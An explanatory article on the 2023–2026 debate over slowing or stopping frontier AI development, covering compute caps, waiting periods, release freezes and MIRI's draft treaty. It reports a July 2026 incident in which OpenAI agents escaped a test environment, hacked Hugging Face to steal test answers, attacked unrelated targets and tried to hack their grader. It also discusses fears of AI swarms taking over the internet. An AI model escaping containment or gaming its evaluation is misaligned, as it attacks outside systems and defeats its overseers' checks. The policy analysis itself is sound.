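# Slowing AI development by degrees or stopping it: compute caps, waiting periods and release freezes

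## What slowing and stopping AI development mean

Slowing AI development means deliberately making AI systems take longer to become more capable. Stopping it means halting all work that makes the most capable systems more capable, either for a fixed period or with no end date, while people keep using existing systems. A company or government can also set partial limits between the two, such as restricting the computing power used for research, making developers wait before they use a new system to build the next one, or withholding new systems from customers while research continues. Since mid-2026, people in the industry have used "pacing" to mean deliberately choosing the speed of development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced some first pacing steps of its own at the end of November 2026.

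The argument concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Few companies can build them. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. The leading Chinese developers compete with less of it.

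### What drives progress

Progress in AI comes from chips, algorithms and researchers. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do a growing share of the researchers' work.

Chips supply compute, the processing capacity that developers measure in operations or chip-hours. More compute lets a company train larger models and run more experiments at once. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Budgets have grown too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 figure.

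Algorithms are the methods that get more out of the same chips, such as a better network design or a way to answer a question with fewer operations. Epoch AI also tracks the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this fall.

The shift of research work from people to AI is more recent, and the most detailed public account of it is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures lines of code, not quality.

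The experiments in the same article are better evidence than the line counts. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to speed the code up. The best model of May 2025 achieved a threefold speedup, and the best of April 2026 achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

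AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. The best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each new generation of models takes twelve months to build, eight generations take eight years. If each generation instead speeds up research enough that the next takes three-quarters as long (12 months, then 9, then just under 7), eight generations take about 43 months, and the total would never exceed 48 months however many more followed. People who study, test and regulate the models would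 then have less than two months between the seventh and eighth generations, instead of a year.

Real research will not follow that curve for long, because the steps that AI cannot speed up will eventually limit the pace. Under Amdahl's law, if 90% of the work goes fifty times faster and the other 10% does not change, the whole goes only about eight and a half times faster. Anthropic reports that it has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If AI took over the remaining steps too, the company expects that the pace would depend on available compute and how quickly AI found more efficient methods. This dependence on compute is why many proposals for slowing AI development target chips.

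Some outsiders were less impressed by the same evidence. In June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University argued in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that a large share of AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but doesn't signal a great leap. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

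### How a company divides its compute

An AI company uses its chips to serve customers, do research and support safety work. Inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests, brings in the revenue. Research compute goes to experiments, AI agents doing research, and training runs, all to make later models more capable. Safety work includes tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, and alignment research, which tries to make a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.

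*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to work such as smaller trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimated shares for final runs were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of money, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs may make up a larger share of the actual operations. Even so, a rule that covered only the big training run would have missed most of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

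These uses are hard to separate. An agent running experiments for its own company uses chips in the same way as a paying customer's agent, and only the purpose differs. Safety work is the least visible use. Denain and Wu's breakdown has no line for it, and they note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. The public has only a rough idea of staffing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but headcount is a poor guide to compute use. The lack of data matters for any limit on research, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company under a limit has a strong incentive to classify it as safety work.

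### Three partial limits and a complete stop

A compute cap limits research compute, either to an absolute amount or to a share of the company's total. A cap on the share still lets research compute grow as the total grows. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year, and at that rate a company that cut its research share to a quarter of its previous level would be back to its old absolute amount in about a year. An inference floor reserves a minimum share of compute for outside customers, so research can use at most the rest.

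Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve later ones for a set time after training, but its use of chips is not restricted. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that research continues during the wait because the company keeps using its previous best model.

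Under a release freeze, a company withholds new models from customers but continues its internal research. The freeze limits how many people can use or misuse the newest model. It doesn't directly restrict any of the inputs to AI progress, and some chips that would otherwise have served customers may become available for research.

A complete stop ends all work that makes frontier models more capable, whether for six months or indefinitely. Existing models may stay in use.

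| Measure | What it forbids | Input it restricts | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release freeze | Offering new models to customers | None directly | All research, with the newest models |
| Waiting period | Using a new model, for a set time, to improve later ones | The newest AI researchers | Research by people and by earlier models |
| Compute cap | Research above a set amount or share of compute | Chips, and through them the testing of new algorithms | Research under the cap; service to customers |
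| Complete stop | All work that makes frontier models more capable | Chips, algorithms and researchers | Use of existing models |

The table orders the measures from lightest to a complete stop, by how much development each leaves running. Ordering them by cost to the company would give a different result, since a long release freeze could badly hurt revenue while hardly affecting research. A measure's severity also depends on its setting, since a compute cap of 90% restricts very little and a cap of zero stops development completely.

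Analysts compare limits using a slowdown factor, which is how many times longer a given amount of progress takes with the limit than without it. If work that would have taken two years takes three, the factor is 1.5 and the delay is one year. The factor applies only while the limit lasts, so a strict limit that collapses after a month can delay progress less than a mild one that holds for two years.

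### The debate from 2023 to November 2026

The first call for a pause to draw wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter did not seek a pause on AI development in general and allowed further work on existing systems, so it is closer to a ceiling on training than to the complete stop people remember it as demanding. It also quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced efforts might one day need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, which is an early form of the compute cap. In 2025, the institute went further with a statement seeking a ban on superintelligence until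 there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it.

Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, argued in a June 2026 article that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier AI development or pause it for a time. The company said it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Someone would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic thought a pause by one lab alone would mostly change which lab was ahead. Critics noted that the article came days after the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and Giansiracusa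 told Scientific American that it was not a genuine call to slow down.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a security test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

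A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz passed on an early count of 546 signers from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google DeepMind (1.9%).

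The wording let people with different aims sign together. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far greater than the text suggests, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still understated. The employees agreed that there should be a way to slow or stop AI development, but left open how far to use it.

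On 12 September Amodei answered part of that question with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing AI development without halting it and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to the company. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication, Altman agreed by half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening while noting that the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose the whole effort as a bid for regulatory capture.

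The agreement did not extend to the whole industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed on its own, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to letting a few companies control it. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid, though slower than it could otherwise be.

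The first concrete measures came on 30 November. Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that the company had delayed the start of training for that model and adopted the 14-day waiting period. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). In the essay that accompanied the measures, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

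There is still disagreement about what such measures are for. On one view, partial limits are more credible than a stop because they are easier to accept. A company can adopt them without waiting for its rivals, and a government can ask for them without shutting down an industry. On another view, limits that are this easy to accept may hardly slow anything, and they give companies and governments an excuse to put off deciding whether to stop, just as AI is taking over more of the research.

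## The case for slowing down without stopping

People who want to slow AI development without stopping it disagree about how dangerous AI is and how long a slowdown should last. Most of them could still accept an argument like this:

1. AI is advancing, or soon will advance, faster than people can make it safe and adapt to it.
2. Some extra time, perhaps only a year or two, would greatly reduce the danger if people used it well.
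3. Companies and governments can slow development by roughly the amount they choose.
4. Stopping would cost more than slowing, because it would delay the benefits of AI and could hand the lead to less careful rivals.

Therefore, companies and governments should slow AI development, and should stop it only if they learn that slowing is not enough.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Premise 4 is partly empirical, since analysts can estimate how much a rival would gain, but it also requires a value judgment about how many years of delay in new medicines are worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

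### Why slow down now

Amodei said in September that he wanted to slow down because AI was already speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

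Others, such as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, worry about the speed itself. Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that while people did most of the research, their slowness left gaps between models. Researchers used those gaps to find out what a new model could do and to develop ways of aligning it. Hammond expects fully automated research to close the gaps. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which now takes three to six months, would arrive at least every 24 hours. He wants the leading companies to agree to leave gaps deliberately.

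On that forecast, even a tenfold slowdown would leave improvements of this size ten days apart, still at least nine times as fast as in mid-2026. So the pace many supporters have in mind is fast by today's standards. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter in July, said he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than the current one. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

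Much therefore depends on whether AI can speed up its own development enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* finds several claims implicit in the July letter, including that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be seriously risky. If the first claim is wrong, a limit designed only to prevent an explosion would have little to prevent. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, relies on a weaker forecast. AI-assisted research could outrun institutions without any explosion, because passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models, and a regulator who relies on quarterly reports can miss a lot between reports.

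### What a year or two could buy

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so researchers can learn from how they go wrong. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

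On this view, the value of a delay depends on when it comes. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof uses "critical window" for the range of capabilities, shortly before the danger begins, in which preparation does the most good. Amodei is in effect claiming that the industry has entered this window.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who also signed the July letter, lists more specific uses for the time, including better interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), independent auditors with practical experience overseeing AI companies, a push to automate alignment research, outside investigations of incidents, and preparation against biological threats. Only some of these need a slowdown. Governments could prepare for engineered diseases at any pace of AI development, but auditors who need months to understand one model can't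 do their job if the next is released within weeks.

The most disputed premise in the case is that a year or two is enough. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on the claim, because the company speeds up the race by competing at the frontier, which it does to pull other companies towards safer practices. Eli Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Thomas, who supports pacing, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as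 human extinction at roughly 40%, but warned that the number changes from day to day.

How long a delay is worth having also depends on what people lose while they wait. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, assuming an idealised world in which everyone keeps to the slowdown. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year of delay adds 0.75 percentage points to the average living person's chance of dying before it arrives. For that person, the delay is worth it if the year's research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, a smaller reduction is enough, because Carlsmith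 puts the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from other causes at only about 0.1% a year.

Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily clear either bar for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, using a similar method but counting only people alive today, concluded that a slowdown of a few years at most would be worthwhile. The same arithmetic is an argument against waiting for proof that AI is safe, because once another year of research lowers the risk by less than the bar, waiting does more harm than good, even if some danger remains.

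### Choosing a speed

Leicht uses "pacing" to include speeding up when people are comfortable with their defences. He divides pacing methods into three types and thinks a lasting policy would combine them in sequence.

Input limits reduce the resources, mainly compute, that go into making AI better. The compute cap and the inference floor are both input limits. They are popular because compute is easy to measure, and they appeal even to people who dislike regulation. Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Sacks has argued for using more of it on good products and less on a process that could get out of control. Leicht mainly worries that companies could game these limits fairly easily.

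Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before it goes further. Leicht argues that pacing and safety legislation are different, since a person could oppose all substantive safety rules and still want AI to advance more slowly, so that defenders have time to react. Such a person is less likely to support a safety gate, because somebody has to write the standard, which brings back the argument about burdensome requirements.

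Speed limits cap how much progress can be made in a given time. Leicht sees them as a practical way to ban what Ball calls "strong recursion", the runaway form of self-improvement, because a company that attempted it would break the limit. Amodei also calls his proposed measures against full recursive self-improvement a "speed limit", but Anthropic's 14-day version is a waiting period, which doesn't limit how much better the next model may be.

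Leicht's political argument is aimed at people who want AI to progress quickly. He expects the speed of progress to alarm American politicians before long, and doubts that the rivalry with China will stop them from acting. Without a careful method available, they may shut down a lab or two, or ban new releases. Mild limits now could prevent a crackdown later. Venkatesh Rao (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The argument works only if a crackdown is likely and mild limits would make it less likely.

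A slowdown may also be easier to time than a pause. If a pause begins too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. To end a pause, someone has to judge that AI has become safe enough to continue. Some supporters of a slowdown say it avoids both problems, because it can begin as soon as governments can arrange it and run until someone builds superintelligence. Under one version, AI would take five to ten years to progress as much as it did in 2025, which is far stricter than anything Ball has in mind.

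This argument removes the need to choose a date for slowing down but requires choosing a rate of development, and a rate that suits today's models could be much too fast for more dangerous ones. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that time gained by slowing down in 2023 would have been wasted, because if a slowdown needs no particular moment, 2023 would have been a fine time to start.

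*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more gradual scheme. Each lab would wait two extra weeks before its next major release, then add another two weeks to the wait after each release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. A lab would reach the 12-week ceiling at its sixth release. The scheme is modeled on nuclear arms control, where the New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits. No company gives up much at any one step, and if one cheats, the others can shorten their waits again. Release dates are public, so anyone can check them, but the scheme does not cover models that a company uses only in its own research.

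The post also suggests that Chinese companies might agree, since a few weeks mean little to a company already months behind and a general slowdown would help it catch up. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, so for him their catching up would be a reason to refuse.

### Why not stop

Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he suggested that the choice was something like accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% as insurance against the risks, and said of AI, "I don’t want to stop the reaction, I want to focus it."

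Only the point about authoritarian states helps to show that a stop is infeasible as well as undesirable. It also counts somewhat against slowing, because a rival that ignored a stop would ignore a slowdown too. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways of holding China back. His argument can therefore support a slowdown no longer than that lead. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, far more than the lead allows, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

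Leicht objects to a pause, calling it a blunder to halt progress and later resume it from a worse position. His objection depends on the position being worse. If rivals have closed the gap, whoever resumes will have less room for caution than before. But the position could be better if rivals also stopped, or if researchers used the time to find better ways to control AI.

Amodei also stands to gain from slowing AI development without stopping it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that in September Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would protect Anthropic's lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

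Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, because outsiders have to be able to verify any promise to slow down. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he promised that OpenAI would take them too. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

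### Rivals and the brakes

Carlsmith is less attached than Amodei to any particular pace. He wants governments and companies to be able to restrain AI development if safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks people who admit that some realistic scenarios call for restraint, but still oppose it, are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

Hammond says that the leading companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more like a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if they all cooperate, and each wants to cooperate as long as the others do. He gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When the rival is rushing, you have reason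 to rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. When the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries rushing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes. Each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so American leaders who insist that China will never slow down could help make that true.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on both sides believing figures close to them. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush no matter what its rival does.

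Carlsmith also doubts that a single long pause is the right approach. He would rather have checks at each new level of capability that could approve the next step as well as forbid it. Such checks are familiar within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and inspectors could assess AI models in the same way while the companies went on competing. Rival countries, however, have no neutral inspector. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international body might need to see how it works, and any staff loyal to China could pass the methods on to a secret project.

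He thinks limits on chips could hold for at least a few years but is much less sure about decades, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a hidden project needs. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress too, by leaving fewer people and chips to work on it, but automated research could speed it up.

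Restraint can also do harm. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. If countries cannot trust a shared inspector, they may merge their AI work into a single project, or let one government impose the rules by force. Restraint could also give authoritarian states an advantage, and a clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up behind the limit and arrive all at once, a risk known as overhang. Most of these dangers grow with the scale and length of the restraint, which favours modest limits over a long global stop. Backlash is an exception, because a weak limit that annoys people and achieves little could also provoke it.

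### What would justify a stop

Amodei says Anthropic would halt development if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely. In 2023 the company set a lower bar, saying it would pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Mowshowitz reprinted an August letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that statement back to the company. A company can fall behind on its procedures and still believe that safe AI is possible, so the 2023 condition would call for a pause in cases where the new one would not. Sanders told the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that the moment for a pause had already come.

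## The case for a complete stop

People who want to stop now reverse Amodei's test and would halt AI development until there is good evidence that continuing is safe. They disagree on who should stop first and for how long, and some would settle for a slowdown if a stop failed.

### The unseen precipice

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog without knowing where the edge is. When he first used the comparison in September, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 km/h to about 50, but that the driver needed to stop the car. After Amodei's November essay, he decided 85 would have been fairer than 50, since by his count a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of models would add less than three months in total.

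The argument assumes that there is a level of capability beyond which people could no longer recover from their mistakes, and that nobody can tell beforehand which model will reach it. If both are true, slowing down only postpones the disaster. Häggström has support on the second assumption from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

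Slowing AI development would give companies more time to respond to danger. That could be enough if tests gave some warning and companies could halt within the time it allowed. It is unclear how much warning they would get. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July did little damage and showed what such agents can do, which supports the view that there will be warnings. But that warning came from the attack itself, and a more capable model's first attack might do more damage.

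A complete stop would also take a long time to put in place. One company can halt training within days, but Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days just to find their AI chips and move them into monitored sites, and the agreement would have to be negotiated first. If the warning is likely to be shorter than that, governments have to start before the danger is clear.

Slowing might also give uncertainty time to clear, as Amodei hopes, if researchers learn from the way current models go wrong. But they could study those same models during a stop, so his point favours slowing over stopping only if they need more capable models to make progress. Scher and colleagues accept that more capable AI would be better at solving alignment problems, but argue that building it means taking the risk that the research is meant to remove.

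Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop too much, because the harm from over-regulating is tiny compared with the harm from under-regulating. Her argument depends on people being able to undo an unnecessary stop. She expects they would, but wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that investors would leave and the field would struggle to restart.

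### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Lifland says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international deal to slow or halt development. If the talks failed, and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless of what it was offered, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

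This reverses Amodei's order, which leaves authoritarian governments until last, and makes slowing development the fallback. The group accepts partial limits, and it welcomed Anthropic's waiting period while asking for a longer one. But it objects to starting with partial limits while a stop may still be possible.

An American pause might end before talks produced a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Arms control talks have usually taken much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. A Chinese government that expected the Americans to give up after six months would have a reason to keep talking and sign nothing, and the Americans would find it hard to tell stalling from ordinary slowness.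 But a government that already feared superintelligence might move much faster than Cold War negotiators did, and an American pause would at least remove its suspicion that the talks were a trick to keep it behind.

### What Plan S would forbid

MIRI's draft agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, is one possible outcome of such talks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto its decisions. Members would restrict training, chips and research together.

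The training limits depend on the number of operations that go into a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval and monitoring, using methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

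DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using them, because developers have published many of them and can't recall them, but the lower limit on further training would prevent large changes to them. Anyone who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show inspectors the code and data. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing.

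Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. So a hobbyist with a small cluster could train small models freely but would find it impractical to reach the banned level.

The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they are not happy to propose it. Their reason, which is also behind Carlsmith's doubts about long-lasting chip limits, is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability needs, by their figures about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would take 81 times as much compute to train today, and eventually home computers would be powerful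 enough to be dangerous. The transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress.

Members would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Work on self-driving cars, medicine and other narrow uses could continue. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban would still be harder to check than the chip rules, because researchers usually try out new methods in small experiments, which would need no permission.

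The compute limits in the draft are already out of date. At the rate of progress it assumes, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with more than three times as much compute in August 2025, roughly the amount used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues expected this and included a safety margin and a procedure for lowering the limits.

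Under this proposal, the stop would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which its proponents say could take decades. They suggest that countries lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. A globally monitored project would then go ahead cautiously. The proponents think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they would rather prepare for a long one that leaders can end early.

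A 30-year stop is hard to justify by the interests of living people alone, unless the danger is very large. Carlsmith estimates that a year of delay benefits the average living person only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. Scher and colleagues say many experts put that risk at about 10%. At Carlsmith's rate, removing a 10% risk completely would justify a stop of about 13 years. A 30-year stop would require a risk above 22%, or concern for people not yet born. The agreement's drafters believe the risk is much higher than 10%, so a long stop is consistent with their view, but a government that accepted only the 10% figure might reasonably want a shorter agreement.

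Proponents of a complete stop acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. On the risk of abuse, they argue that without an agreement a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it.

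### What a stop leaves running

People would keep using existing models under Plan S, and those models would keep getting more useful. The draft would restrict any method that changes a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but not prompting, which changes only the instructions a model receives.

Developers can get much better performance from a model without changing its parameters. They can improve the software that lets it run programs, read files and work for hours at a time, and the same model can score very differently on coding tests depending on that software. They can also write better instructions for particular jobs and add automatic checks. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, two give a 75% chance of success and three give 87.5%, at two and three times the cost.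 Companies could also run several agents as a team, though this is harder to do well.

Inspectors could do little about any of this, because most of it is text files and short programs. Testing it takes some compute, but much less than training a frontier model. The gains may level off, because developers tend to find the easiest improvements first and some methods may need a smarter model than anyone has.

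A training stop would still let people build better tools around existing models. People who fear superintelligence can probably tolerate that if the models are well short of it. But job losses and cyberattacks would continue to grow, so a training stop is a weaker measure than it sounds for people who mainly fear those. They would also need rules on how people use models.

The best reason Scher and colleagues give for not waiting is that a later stop would be harder to enforce. They warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more intrusive inspection. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find better algorithms fast enough to make up for the limits on chips. They wrote this in 2025, and Claude now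 writes most of Anthropic's code. A stop that covers only training becomes less adequate with each new generation of models.

### Could anyone make it happen?

Amodei argues that a stop is infeasible because rivals would carry on. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already warned in June that slowing down unilaterally might make the world less safe for the same reason.

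Supporters of a stop usually answer objections to a unilateral pause by pointing out that most plans are mutual. In Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause while a supporter keeps explaining that China would pause too and that people in both countries could go on using the models they have. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret.

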